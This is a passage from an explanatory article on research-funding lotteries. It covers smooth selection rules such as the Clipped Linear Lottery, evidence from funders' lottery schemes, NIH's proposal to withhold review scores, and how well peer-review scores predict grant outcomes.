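| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2025 talks | 31 points | 53 points |
| NeurIPS 2024 talks | 32 points | 63 points |
| Swiss grants | 47 points | 92 points |

In one NeurIPS test with places for half the papers, changing a single score by one point under MERIT slightly changed many papers' chances of selection. The gains and losses added up to about 206 places.

These are the worst cases among thousands of possible changes, most of which would have much smaller effects. An ordinary ranking has a more extreme worst case, since a single point can move a candidate from certain rejection to certain selection. So a lottery with sharp cutoffs may still be an improvement for candidates near the line. But if a funder introduced the lottery to stop one reviewer's mood from deciding a grant, it only partly achieves that.

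### The Clipped Linear Lottery

Goldberg and colleagues designed the Clipped Linear Lottery to remove these jumps. Across a range of scores, a candidate's chance of selection rises linearly from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Machine learning researchers had already used the same formula for other purposes.

The inputs are the review scores (rescaled to between 0 and 1), the number of places, and a limit on how much the selection probabilities may change when the scores change.

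1. Combine each candidate's reviews into one score u, such as the average.
2. Multiply it by a slope w.
3. Add the same number b, the intercept, to every result. If a result is below 0, set it to 0, and if it is above 1, set it to 1.
4. Choose b so that the results add up to k. These are the selection probabilities.
5. Draw k candidates with those probabilities.

In the 2026 paper's example, four candidates compete for two places, with a slope of 2 and an intercept of −0.6. The middle two candidates must score 0.4 and 0.7 to give the stated results. The lowest candidate can have any score up to 0.3, which guarantees rejection, and the highest can have any score from 0.8 up, which guarantees a place. The table uses 0.2 and 0.9 for these two.

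| Candidate | Score u | 2u | 2u − 0.6 | Selection probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

The probabilities add up to 2, as they should. An intercept of −0.5 would have given 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 2.2.

The funder can carry out the draw with one random number. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line of length 2, so that candidate 2 occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.2, candidate 3 from 0.2 to 1, and candidate 4 from 1 to 2. It then picks a random point between 0 and 1 and a second point one unit further on. The candidates whose stretches contain these points get the places. If the first point is 0.35, the second is 1.35, and candidates 3 and 4 are selected. The same method works for MERIT.

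If better reviews raise candidate 2's score from 0.4 to 0.5, the intercept falls to −0.7 and the selection probabilities become 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Candidate 2's probability rises by 0.1 and candidate 3's falls by 0.1, so no candidate's probability changes abruptly.

### The smoothness guarantee and its price

Goldberg and colleagues call a rule L-smooth if, for any change in the reviews,

total change in selection probabilities ≤ L × total change in review scores

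Both totals add up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs. A smaller L means a steadier rule. To achieve a given L, the funder sets the slope to

w = L / (2D)

D is the most that the candidates' combined scores can change, in total, per unit of change in the reviews. If the score is the average of r reviews, D = 1/r. The formula has a factor of 2 because the number of places is fixed, so a gain for one candidate has to come from others. In the example with a slope of 2, three reviews per candidate would give D = 1/3 and L = 4/3.

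A flatter slope spreads places over more candidates, including weaker ones, and so increases the regret: the total score of the top k candidates minus the expected total score of those selected. Goldberg and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ k(1 − k/n)D / (2L)

where k is the number of places, n the number of candidates, and D and L are as above. For the four candidates the bound is 2 × (1 − 2/4) × (1/3) / (8/3) = 0.125. The actual regret is smaller. The two best scores add up to 1.6, while the lottery gives an expected total of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.54, so the regret is 0.06.

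The first part of the bound, k(1 − k/n), is the largest regret that a uniform draw among all candidates can have. The rest shows how much the reviews reduce that regret. Doubling either L or the number of reviews halves the bound. Except at very strict smoothness levels, no L-smooth rule based on average scores can have a worst-case regret below (1 − k/n) times this bound. If 30% of candidates are selected, another such rule could therefore improve on the bound by at most 30%.

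Goldberg and colleagues also compared the Clipped Linear Lottery with softmax sampling, a common rule in machine learning that gives every candidate some chance, which rises exponentially with the score. At the same guaranteed smoothness, the Clipped Linear Lottery had lower regret on the Swiss, NeurIPS and ICLR reviews. It also passes the budget test, which the other rules can fail, because adding places raises the intercept and so never lowers a candidate's chance.

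But when there are few reviewers, smoothness limits how much good reviews can raise a candidate's chance of selection. Goldberg and colleagues describe values of L from 1/r upwards as especially natural. At L = 1/r, the slope is only 1/2, so a candidate with perfect reviews has a chance at most 50 percentage points higher than one with the worst possible reviews.

A narrow lottery is hard to make smooth, as the panel with 100 proposals and 30 grants shows. Three reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 6, so a one-point change by one reviewer moves the average by a third of a point. The narrow lottery for places 25 to 40 covers averages from 4.1 to 4.4, a range of 0.3 points. One reviewer can therefore lift a proposal from the bottom of the pool to a certain grant by adding one point.

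To keep one such change from moving a proposal's chance by more than 20 percentage points, the ramp has to be 1.67 points long. About 67 proposals would then enter the draw, and only three or four would be certain of a grant, if the averages follow a bell curve that fits the scores at places 25 and 40. With the reliability of 0.75 assumed earlier, the winners' average quality would be about 0.82 standard deviations above that of all applicants, compared with 0.98 for the narrow lottery and 1.00 for an ordinary ranking. With twelve reviewers per proposal, a ramp of 0.42 points would meet the same 20-point limit. A funder that can't add reviewers therefore has to choose between keeping the draw small and limiting how much one such change can affect a proposal's chance.

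### Which rule for which aim?

The Swiss rule seems the best starting point for a funder whose only worry is near ties at the funding line. It corrects for leniency, uses the size of the differences between proposals, and leaves few grants to chance. The funder should check that its intervals allow for disagreement between panels, and should fix the budget before it announces anyone's chances.

MERIT suits a funder that trusts clear differences between proposals but not the numerical scale, or that suspects bias of unknown size and wants a guarantee against the worst case. The Clipped Linear Lottery suits a funder that trusts the scale but wants to limit any single reviewer's influence. It is also the closest of the four to Broome's idea that a stronger claim should bring a better chance. A uniform draw is right only if the scores above the threshold carry almost no information, as with conference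 talks, or if the funder has a reason to ignore them, such as a strong bias.

Smoothness and respect for dominance can conflict. Suppose the quality intervals are so narrow that none overlap. Dominance then requires the funder to select exactly the top k candidates. If a tiny change in one review swaps the candidates ranked k and k + 1, the selection probability of one drops from 1 to 0, which violates smoothness.

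Goldberg and colleagues offer two solutions. The funder can keep the Clipped Linear Lottery as it is and widen the intervals until each extends at least half the length of the ramp on either side of the candidate's score. One candidate then dominates another only if their scores differ by more than the whole ramp, so either the better one is above the ramp and certain of a place, or the worse one is below it and has no chance. For the panel with the 1.67-point ramp, a lead of 1.5 points would then not count as clear. Alternatively, the funder can keep its intervals and adjust the probabilities to the nearest ones that respect dominance, but it then loses the guarantee that one review can have only a limited effect.

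## What happened when funders introduced lotteries?

Lotteries have brought some funders more applicants, and a draw held before anyone writes a full proposal seems to save a lot of work. The evidence that a draw after review makes the winners more diverse or saves reviewers' time is much weaker. Most evaluations compare calls that used a lottery with earlier calls that did not, and funders usually make other changes at the same time. When the UK's Natural Environment Research Council introduced a partial lottery in 2023, it also closed its separate scheme for new investigators, as NERC (2025) notes in its own analysis.

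The table lists the main schemes with published results, and other causes that each comparison cannot rule out.

| Scheme | Role of the draw | Comparison | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explorer Grants, New Zealand, from 2013 | Chooses among all proposals a panel approves | None, only a survey of applicants | Short, anonymous applications |
| Experiment!, Volkswagen Foundation, draw from 2017 | Awards about half the money | The jury's own choices | Career stage, which also affects the share of women |
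| Small grants, British Academy, from 2022 | Chooses among all proposals above a threshold | Two fellowship schemes, before and after | Publicity, changes in demand for small grants |
| Pushing the Frontiers, NERC, from 2023 | Settles the tier below the best proposals | The two schemes it replaced | No separate route for new investigators, wider diversity work |
| Freiraum, German teaching grants, draw from 2023 | Decides who may write a full proposal | First come, first served in 2022 | A much shorter first step, an extra reviewer |
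| Research culture fund, University of Leeds, 2023 | Settles the middle group | The 2022 round | Yes-or-no criteria, reviewers working in pairs |
| 1000 Ideas, Austrian Science Fund, from 2019 | Chooses among proposals a jury finds fundable | The fund's conventional project grants | Anonymity, small grants, a call for risky ideas |

### Who applies

The clearest increase in applications came at the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences. Davies and Ingram cite interim figures showing 32% more applications than in the last year of the old system. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...*, put the increase at about 500 people a year. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in applications for the small grants with the change for the academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships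 over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that made the academy as a whole more popular.

Applications rose in every demographic group examined. The rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian applicants, so white applicants made up a smaller share. But the design cannot separate the effect of the draw from the effect of publicity about it, or from a change in demand for small grants but not fellowships. Someone who needs a little money for archive visits may respond to different pressures from someone who needs a salary for several years.

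Some people may have applied because they thought a lottery improved their chances. Davies and Ingram mention a review in which three other funders received more applications after introducing a draw, reportedly for that reason. The average applicant would be wrong to think this, because if the number of grants stays the same, 32% more applications cut the average chance of winning by about a quarter. But a lottery may still improve the chances of people whom the old system seldom funded.

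NERC received about 605 applications in the four rounds before it introduced the lottery and about the same number in the four rounds after. These totals are weak evidence of the lottery's appeal, because quotas restrict how many proposals universities can submit. The share of applicants from ethnic minorities rose from 6.5% to 9.7%, and the share declaring a disability rose from 1.7% to 5.8%, while the share of women stayed at 27 to 28%. NERC does not attribute these increases to the lottery, because the pool of eligible researchers and the effects of its other diversity work may also have changed. Fewer applicants declined to answer the disability question, so part of that increase may come from people who would previously not have disclosed a disability.

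At Leeds, the number of applications fell only slightly, from 35 to 32. Of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire, seven said the lottery had not influenced their decision to apply, and three said it had put them off, although they still applied. Researchers whom the lottery deterred completely would not have received the questionnaire.

### Who wins

The British Academy's interim figures also show that awards to applicants from ethnic minorities rose from 18% under the old system to 27%. These are probably shares of all awards, which can rise because more people from a group apply, because those who apply succeed more often, or both. Only a higher success rate would be an effect of the draw on selection.

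NERC did the most to separate the draw from the rest of the selection process. Its panels sort proposals into tiers, fund the highest tier outright and draw lots in the next one. White applicants' success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than that of other applicants under the old schemes, and about 9 points higher under the new one. The gaps by sex and disability also narrowed, but all three changes were small enough to be due to chance. NERC calculated a one in eight chance that all three gaps would narrow if nothing had really changed.

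NERC then calculated what other draws from the same pool would have produced. A typical draw would have left gaps of roughly 4 points for sex, 12 for ethnicity and 8 for disability, while the actual draw left gaps of 2, 9 and 7. So some of the improvement was luck, and the gaps could just as easily widen again in the next draw.

Even a draw among all fundable proposals would have done little to narrow the gaps. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, a wide draw removed about three-quarters of the disadvantage for a penalised applicant at the funding line. In a draw among all fundable proposals, a group's expected success rate depends only on the share of its proposals judged fundable, so the groups must already have differed at that threshold. Biased reviewers could cause this, but so could differences in the time and support applicants had for writing.

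The Volkswagen Foundation's results are more favourable to lotteries. Its Experiment! scheme funded daring ideas in the natural and life sciences and engineering, and received over 5,000 applications for 183 grants between 2013 and 2021. The foundation added a lottery in 2017. According to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, a panel picked the strongest proposals for half the money, and the lottery picked the other winners. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, an account of a talk by the programme's director, says the lottery pool also contained proposals the jury had rated "top". This may be why sources disagree about how to classify the scheme.

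With the lottery, more early-career researchers, women and people from small subjects won grants. The applicant pool stayed much the same, so a change in who applied is unlikely to explain this. The Volkswagen Foundation attributes the rise in women to the draw helping early-career researchers, more of whom are women. If that is right, the jury had been favouring more senior applicants even though it did not know their names. The foundation awarded only some of the 183 grants by lot, so chance may have contributed to the changes, as it did at NERC.

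### Did women do better in the German scheme?

Freiraum, the university teaching programme that Luebber and colleagues studied, has produced the most quoted result. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that putting a lottery before peer review can raise women's chance of success by almost a quarter. But the figure in the study is for women's share of the winners, not their chance of success.

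| | 2022, first come, first served | 2023, lottery first | 2024, lottery first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women among applicants | 40.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Women among winners | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Winners | 234 | 174 | 152 |
| Women's success rate (approximate) | 33% | 4% | 3% |

The last row follows from the other figures in Luebber and colleagues' paper. Success rates fell sharply for both women and men because thousands of people entered each lottery, whereas in 2022 the foundation had stopped taking applications once it had 600 proposals. Women's success rate improved relative to men's. In 2022, about 33% of women and 37% of men who managed to apply won a grant, while in the lottery years women did slightly better than men.

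About half of the increase in women's share of winners in 2024 matches the increase in their share of applicants. The rest arose later, in the draw, in the decision to write a full proposal, or in the review. A fair draw does not favour women on average, though it can by chance. The reviewing had also changed, from one academic and one student per proposal in 2022 to two academics and one student afterwards.

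The increase itself is uncertain. Luebber and colleagues used one-sided tests, assuming that the lottery would not reduce women's share, and obtained p-values of 0.047 and 0.043 for winners. Two-sided tests would give about 0.09 for both years, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 90% confidence interval for the rise in 2024 is 0.8 to 17.8 percentage points.

The comparison with 2022 is also unusual because that year's process was first come, first served, which rewards people who can drop everything and write a proposal quickly. That is harder for anyone with children to look after or a heavy teaching load, so almost any procedure that gave people more time might have helped women. Luebber and colleagues suggest that the short expression of interest lowers the barrier to applying, which is plausible, but a funder could ask for one without holding a draw.

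### Which ideas win

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) set up its 1000 Ideas program to fund research that its normal reviewers would probably consider too speculative. The fund's scientific board screens anonymous applications, an international jury picks the fundable ones, and a draw can then decide which of those receive awards. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, which the fund commissioned, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) found that under the lottery, success depended less on an applicant's past citations and more on signs of novelty, such as unusual combinations of fields.

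A draw should weaken the influence of past citations. It can also remove a penalty that reviewers place on novel work, but it can't create a preference for it, because unusual and conventional ideas have the same chance of being drawn. If the winners really were more novel than the fundable pool, that would be luck, whereas any greater novelty in the pool than among the applicants would come from the jury's selection.

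In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre describes the result as a comparison with the fund's conventional project grants. The 1000 Ideas grants differ from those in several ways besides the draw. They are worth €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years, reviewers do not know who the applicants are, and the fund tells everyone in advance that it accepts failure. Any of these could attract or favour unusual ideas. The evaluation supports the programme as a whole fairly well, but it is hard to say how much the lottery contributes.

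### How much work does a lottery save?

Applicants do most of the work in a grant competition, so a lottery could save the most time by reducing their work. The New Zealand results suggest that a draw after review doesn't do this. Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 each. The median applicant spent ten days on a six-page form. Knowing about the lottery didn't change how long 75% of them spent on their application, while 16% spent less time and 5% spent more.

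Most of the competition in the scheme is still about convincing the panel. Three panel members each vote yes or no on a proposal, and two yeses put it into the draw. Between 2013 and 2019 the council received 394 applications. The panels rejected 308, and the council funded 56 (65%) of the remaining 86. In 2016 and 2018 it funded every proposal the panels had approved, so the draw had no effect in those years.

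In a lottery-first scheme, most applicants never write a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate that applying, reviewing and administering cost €4.19 million in the 2024 Freiraum round, or 8.4% of the €50 million budget. They estimate that a conventional call would have cost €13.13 million, so the lottery saved 68%.

The estimate for the conventional call depends on how many people would have written a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues asked applicants how likely they would have been to write one, but only 15.6% responded. Respondents may have been keener than the average applicant, and they may have overstated how likely they were to write a proposal.

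On average, an expression of interest took the applicant and any collaborators about 11 hours, and a full proposal took about 72. Three reviewers together spent nearly six hours on each proposal. That comes to roughly 65,000 hours for 6,033 expressions of interest, 33,000 for 461 full proposals and under 3,000 for the reviews. The €13.13 million implies that about 4,000 people would have written full proposals in a conventional call. If only 2,000 had done so, the saving would drop to about a third, and below about 1,300 the lottery would have taken more time than a conventional call. These estimates count hours instead of wages and leave out administration. Given the demand, the lottery probably did save time, but 68% is an optimistic figure.

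By the same calculation, nearly two-thirds of the work went into texts of at most 1,500 characters, which no reviewer scored before the draw. A funder could save more work by asking only for a name and a title, but the short text may discourage people who have no real idea from applying.

Lotteries are expected to save reviewers and panels time because they don't have to rank proposals of similar quality. NERC mentions this as a possible benefit but did not measure it, and the Volkswagen Foundation also saw the lottery as a relief for its jury. At Leeds, four of the seven reviewers who replied said they had spent as much time as they would have under a traditional system, and the other three were unsure. They still had to read every proposal carefully. Davies and Ingram also reviewed earlier studies and found little evidence that partial lotteries save time.

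The administrators at Leeds had an easier round. They needed 14 reviewers instead of 20, and no reviews were missing, compared with 15 the year before. But each proposal had two readers instead of three, and the reviewers worked in pairs, which probably made them less likely to forget the deadline.

The UK government has a team that tests the processes of the country's main public research funder, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* describes the evidence on partial randomisation as not very strong. It is more positive about a trial of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another. That trial saved significant administrative time and produced decisions much faster, although about two-thirds of survey respondents doubted that the method would give them suitable reviewers.

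Reviewing took only about 7% of the hours spent on each full Freiraum proposal, so even a large cut in panel time would be small compared with the applicants' effort. A funder that wants to reduce the total time spent should therefore look first at how many people write proposals.

### What applicants and reviewers think

In New Zealand, 63% of respondents found the lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. For other types of grant, 40% supported using a lottery and 37% opposed it.

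The 63% figure may be too high, because winners liked the lottery more and were also more likely to reply. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78% of the winners who replied found the lottery acceptable (61% replied), compared with 44% of the respondents whom the panel had rejected (24% replied). If the people who did not reply thought like others with the same result, support among all applicants from those years would be about 50%. But applicants in 2019 answered before they knew their results, and 74% of them accepted the lottery. They may have been more hopeful than people who had already lost, or more used to the idea.

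Freiraum's applicants split almost evenly, with 49.6% preferring a lottery before peer review and 47.8% preferring conventional review. About 84% preferred the lottery for the amount of work involved, but only 35% thought it fairer and 25% expected it to fund better projects. Reviewers were also split, at 52% to 48%. The applicants had chosen to enter a lottery, so support among all German university staff could be lower.

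Krach, who co-wrote the study, told Times Higher Education that people often worry about losing brilliant ideas. Drawing 500 out of 5,792 means that any particular brilliant idea has a 91% chance of going unread. Luebber replies that nobody has shown that other systems are better at finding such ideas. This is fair for the few best proposals, but reviewers can at least remove bad ones, while the draw gives them the same chance as the others.

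Davies and Ingram's questionnaire at Leeds is small but gives a better sense of what people object to. Of 12 applicants, four were not at all convinced by the case for the lottery and two were totally convinced. Reviewers and moderators were more positive, although all the moderators belonged to the team running the scheme. One reviewer complained that the proposals they thought best had lost the draw while merely good ones won, and found this "really dissatisfying and wrong". Another noticed that every proposal they let through reduced the chances of the others. A third, when unsure about a score, hoped that the bid would get its chance in the draw. So the lottery affected the scoring as well as the final selection.

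Some losing applicants at Leeds could not tell from their letters whether they had lost the draw or failed the quality threshold. The university could have fixed this with one clear sentence. Others found bad luck easier to accept than criticism, but were frustrated that they had nothing to improve. The protocol also allowed organisers to repeat the draw if the winners seemed to come disproportionately from privileged groups. They did not need to, but if organisers can reject a draw after seeing the result, proposals no longer have equal chances and applicants have less assurance that nobody influenced the outcome.

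People who run or win lotteries generally accept them. Some panel members at the Swiss National Science Foundation had reservations that faded over time, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. The Volkswagen Foundation's jury members all came to favour the procedure, and the foundation reported no complaints from applicants. In a survey of its grantees, 92% valued the lottery for promoting equal opportunities and 84% for encouraging risky applications. But the New Zealand survey shows how much winning a grant can affect people's answers.

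Support also depends on what the panel does before the draw. Several New Zealand applicants accepted the draw only if the proposals in it were of equal merit. Ten suggested that other grant schemes use a lottery with a bypass, funding outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots for the rest. These responses fit the case for keeping the pool narrow, and they suggest that applicants object less to chance itself than to chance overriding differences they believe reviewers can see.

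### How far lotteries have spread

Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026) reports that more funders have begun using lotteries to break ties. The number of schemes has grown since 2016, when Barnett could find only one. The sums are still modest. Explorer Grants made up 2% of the New Zealand council's annual spending, according to Liu and colleagues, and the Austrian fund has spent €16.32 million on 1000 Ideas across all its calls.

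Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of the largest private research funders in the world, made a somewhat larger commitment. Mesa reports in *Q&A*, an interview about the plan, that the foundation would choose some winners by lot for three years in two types of grant, worth about $500,000 and $800,000 each. The two types made up roughly 10% of its research project funding. The foundation hoped to reduce bias in its committees and fund more innovative work. Comparing these grants with its other awards would not isolate the effect of the draw, because the grants also differ in size and purpose.

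Some funders now have enough experience with lotteries to decide whether to continue. FWF has reaffirmed 1000 Ideas as a separate programme with "the possibility of partial randomization", though it will carry out the evaluation's recommendations only if its budget for 2027 to 2029 allows. Villum Foundation has drawn lots among expressions of interest in two successive rounds, according to Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods*. The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment!, one of the best-known programmes to use a lottery, has ended.

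Most of these programmes give small grants for early or unconventional ideas. Such grants suit a trial because a bad draw wastes little money and reviewers find speculative proposals especially hard to rank. But the results may not apply to large grants that a laboratory needs to survive, where applicants would have more to lose and reviewers might have better evidence to judge them by.

### A reform without a draw

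A funder that distrusts small differences in score can also hide the scores and let officials choose. The US National Institutes of Health proposed this in its August 2026 *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*.

At present, at least three assigned reviewers give each application a preliminary score from 1 to 9. The panel generally discusses the better half, and then every voting member gives a final score. NIH averages these into one overall impact score, which it reports to the applicant and to the officials who recommend awards. Under the proposal, panels would do all of this as before, but NIH would report only a category:

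- "Most competitive" for the top 25% of scores.
- "Competitive" for the next 25%.
- "Not discussed" for the rest.

NIH would use the overall score to assign the category, then withhold that score from everyone involved in the decision, including its programme staff, institute leaders and advisory councils. They would still see the written critiques, the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria and a summary of any panel discussion.

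The first reason NIH gives is that review scores are noisy. Its working group started from the view that they are estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability", which is also the main premise of the argument for lotteries. The second is that officials should consider factors besides scores. In November 2025 NIH adopted a funding strategy that moves its institutes away from fixed cutoffs and asks them to consider health priorities, the workforce, the budget and the balance of their portfolios. NIH argues that without an overall score, staff would pay more attention to what reviewers wrote, and that the change would bring it into line with other federal funders such as the National Science Foundation.

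The proposal closely resembles Fang and Casadevall's lottery, except that officials would make the final choice instead of a computerized draw. If an institute has money for 10% of applications, the "most competitive" category holds two and a half times as many as it can fund, which is about the size of the pool Fang and Casadevall wanted.

The effect on the winners' quality depends on how well the officials choose. In the normal model used earlier, with a reliability of 0.61, the top 10% by score average 1.37 standard deviations better than all applicants, while a random selection from the top 25% averages 0.99. Officials would have to recover that difference from the critiques and criterion scores, or from knowledge that reviewers lacked. They may well recover some of it, but they would lack the most reliable single number the panel produced. A category that treats the best application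 like one at the 25th percentile hides large differences as well as small ones.

The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) asked NIH to withdraw the plan. AIBS (2026) argues that the overall score is the only result that captures every panel member's vote after the discussion, so removing it would weaken the panel. It accepts that scores are imperfect but says imperfect information is much more useful than none. If NIH goes ahead, AIBS wants it to run a pilot first, use categories more like those of other agencies, and keep showing the scores to staff and advisory councils.

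The Open Research Funders Group (ORFG) also objects to withholding scores from decision-makers and says it is unclear how NIH would weigh and document the other factors. It asked NIH to publish the evidence behind the plan. Its proposed alternatives include reporting the uncertainty of each score and experimenting with partial lotteries. Either would deal with false precision without giving officials more discretion.

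That discretion is the main point of dispute. Nature's *NIH proposes major revamp of how it scores research grant proposals* (2026) reports that supporters want to end a false sense of precision, while critics fear more political interference. In Stone's terms, a draw, unlike an official's judgement, keeps both good and bad reasons out of the final choice. An official can notice, for example, that an institute already funds five similar projects. But an applicant who loses to a lower-scored rival would have no score to point to, and an advisory council would find it harder to see if weaker proposals with political support kept winning.

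Comments closed on 13 October 2026. NIH had described its request as being for planning purposes only, not as a policy, and had promised to publish an analysis of the responses. The Open Research Funders Group still referred to the changes as proposed when it published a summary of its response on 3 November.

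## Do candidates chosen by lot do worse than candidates chosen by judgement?

The better scores predict what a project later achieves, the more NIH's officials would lose by not seeing the overall score, and the worse a lottery's winners are likely to do compared with projects chosen by judgement.

How much worse candidates chosen by lot do, if at all, can differ between the full range of applications and near ties, as agreement between reviewers can. A lottery used only for near ties loses only the information the scores contain about which of those candidates are better.

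### Two analyses of the same NIH grants

NIH converts review scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best. A 2015 analysis of more than 130,000 projects NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 found that projects with better percentiles consistently had more publications, citations and patents. After adjusting for the applicants' records and institutions, grants with percentiles about ten points worse received 15% fewer citations than others reviewed by the same committee in the same year.

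In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. They concluded that reviewers have little ability to predict which good applications will be productive.

The numbers are compatible with both conclusions. In the restricted data, each percentile point corresponded to a difference of 9.6 citations on average, so two grants ten points apart would differ by about 96, which is a lot when half of all grants have fewer than 128. But individual grants scattered around this trend with a standard deviation of about 600 citations, and percentiles explained less than 1% of the variation. The scores therefore help predict the average of a thousand grants but barely help predict the result of a particular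 one. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

Restricting the range also weakens the correlation, just as it lowered the measured agreement between reviewers. The standard deviation of the percentiles was 10.2 points in the full data and 5.6 in the restricted data. If the slope and scatter stayed the same, this narrower spread alone would roughly halve the correlation. It comes to about 0.09 among the best-scored grants.

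Fang and colleagues also report that a grant in the more-cited half had a better percentile than one in the less-cited half about 54% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. (They add that if NIH could fund only half of these grants and went by percentile, one from the more-cited half would have a 58% chance. That looks too high. The average percentiles of the two halves, 9.2 and 9.9, imply about 53%.)

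Their argument that applications with percentiles from 3 to 20 are indistinguishable is weaker than it looks. It rests on the finding that no group in that range differed significantly from its neighbours in citations, whereas grants with percentiles of 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest. With about 4,900 grants at each percentile, chance alone makes the averages of two neighbouring groups differ by around 12 citations, more than the 9.6 that the trend predicts. So the comparison would probably have missed a steady trend even if one ran through the whole range.

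But a steady trend of this size makes hardly any difference in a near tie. The better-scored of two grants would collect more citations about 54% of the time if their scores were ten points apart, and about 50.4% of the time if they were one point apart.

### What these results imply for a lottery

Suppose NIH can fund a tenth of its applications. It could fund the best 8% directly and draw the remaining grants from those between the 8th and 12th percentiles. If the trend of 9.6 citations per point holds throughout, this would reduce citations by about two per grant awarded. Fang and Casadevall favour a much wider draw, among the top 20%. By their own estimate of the trend, that would reduce citations by about 48 per grant, or a sixth of the average in the full data. This loss isn't negligible, though other reasons might justify it.

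In both analyses, the very best scores had some predictive value. In the 2015 analysis, the link between scores and exceptional papers was steepest at the top. Grants with percentiles near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, roughly the total number of such papers from an average grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles there was almost no difference. This supports funding the top proposals without a draw. An average over thousands of grants can reveal a tendency too weak to make two committees agree about individual cases, so this result need not conflict with NeurIPS, where two committees hardly agreed on which papers deserved talks.

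Some of the trend may be unrelated to the reviewers' judgement. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH became stricter, so recent grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations. The 2015 analysis compared grants from the same year, so this cannot explain its result. Also, when NIH funds applications beyond its normal cutoff, it often does so late in the year and with reduced budgets, which could make poorly scored projects less productive.

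Two smaller studies, each of a single NIH institute, found no correlation. One had just over 400 grants and would probably have missed a correlation of 0.09. The other had 1,492 grants and should have had about a 90% chance of detecting a correlation that size, so scores may well be more predictive in some fields than in others.

### The missing results of rejected proposals

All these figures come from funded proposals, so they leave out the proposals that reviewers liked least, where reviewers' judgement is probably most useful. Researchers can't simply look up what became of those proposals, because applicants often abandon a rejected project or rewrite it heavily, as Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023) note in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* (Should lotteries partly replace funding decisions?). If a rejected applicant publishes less, the lack of a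 grant may also be the reason.

Mutz and Daniel had earlier estimated statistically what proposals rejected by the Austrian Science Fund would have produced. The correlation between review scores and research output was 0.26 among funded proposals and rose to 0.49 when the rejected ones were included. That is about the increase expected from range restriction if the fund had taken the top quarter by score. But nobody can check the estimated outcomes, because the rejected projects never took place.

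Even with the higher correlation of 0.49, peer review barely separates proposals with similar scores. If scores and outcomes are normally distributed, the better-scored of two proposals would turn out better 79% of the time when their scores are two standard deviations apart, but only 53% of the time when they are 0.2 apart. So even if peer review predicts success quite well overall, a funder can lose very little by drawing lots among proposals near the funding line.

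The 2015 analysis also gives a hint about how well officials might use the discretion that NIH wants to give them. About 1% of the funded grants had percentiles worse than 50, so officials must have had special reasons for choosing them. Within this group, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. The officials may have recognised something the reviewers missed, but picking a few exceptions is a different task from choosing routinely among hundreds of good applications.

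### The comparison at the Volkswagen Foundation

A funder can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing some projects by judgement and others by lot, giving both groups the same money, and comparing the results. While its lottery was running, the Volkswagen Foundation announced that it would compare the projects' results and quality. Its Experiment! scheme was well suited to the comparison because the jury and the lottery chose about the same number of projects from the same applicants.

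Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that the final evaluation found no difference between the two groups in patent applications or scientific articles, and that 60% of projects in each group led to publications. DORA adds that later funding and career effects were also very similar. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the scheme, concludes that the foundation increased diversity and fairness without lowering quality.

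The numbers are too small to show whether drawn projects do worse. Röbbecke and Simon (2023), in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Risky research and partly randomised review), count 117 awards in the lottery years, about half of them drawn. With at most 58 or 59 projects in each group, the difference between two publication rates of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The drawn projects' true chance of producing a publication could therefore be well below or well above that of the projects chosen by judgement.

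The table shows how many projects such a comparison would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the jury's advantage. The number depends on how closely the jury's ranking within the pool correlates with later results. The table assumes that the jury and the lottery each pick 17 proposals from a pool of 50.

| Correlation with later results | Lottery draws from all 50 | Lottery draws from the 33 the jury did not pick |
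| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.26, as among funded Austrian proposals | about 200 | about 90 |
| 0.09, as among the best-scored NIH grants | about 1,700 | about 730 |

The two columns differ because the foundation included the jury's favourites in the lottery. If it drew a favourite and counted it in both groups, the groups would overlap and look more alike. If it drew a replacement instead, the drawn group would contain only proposals that the jury had passed over. The foundation had too few projects in either case.

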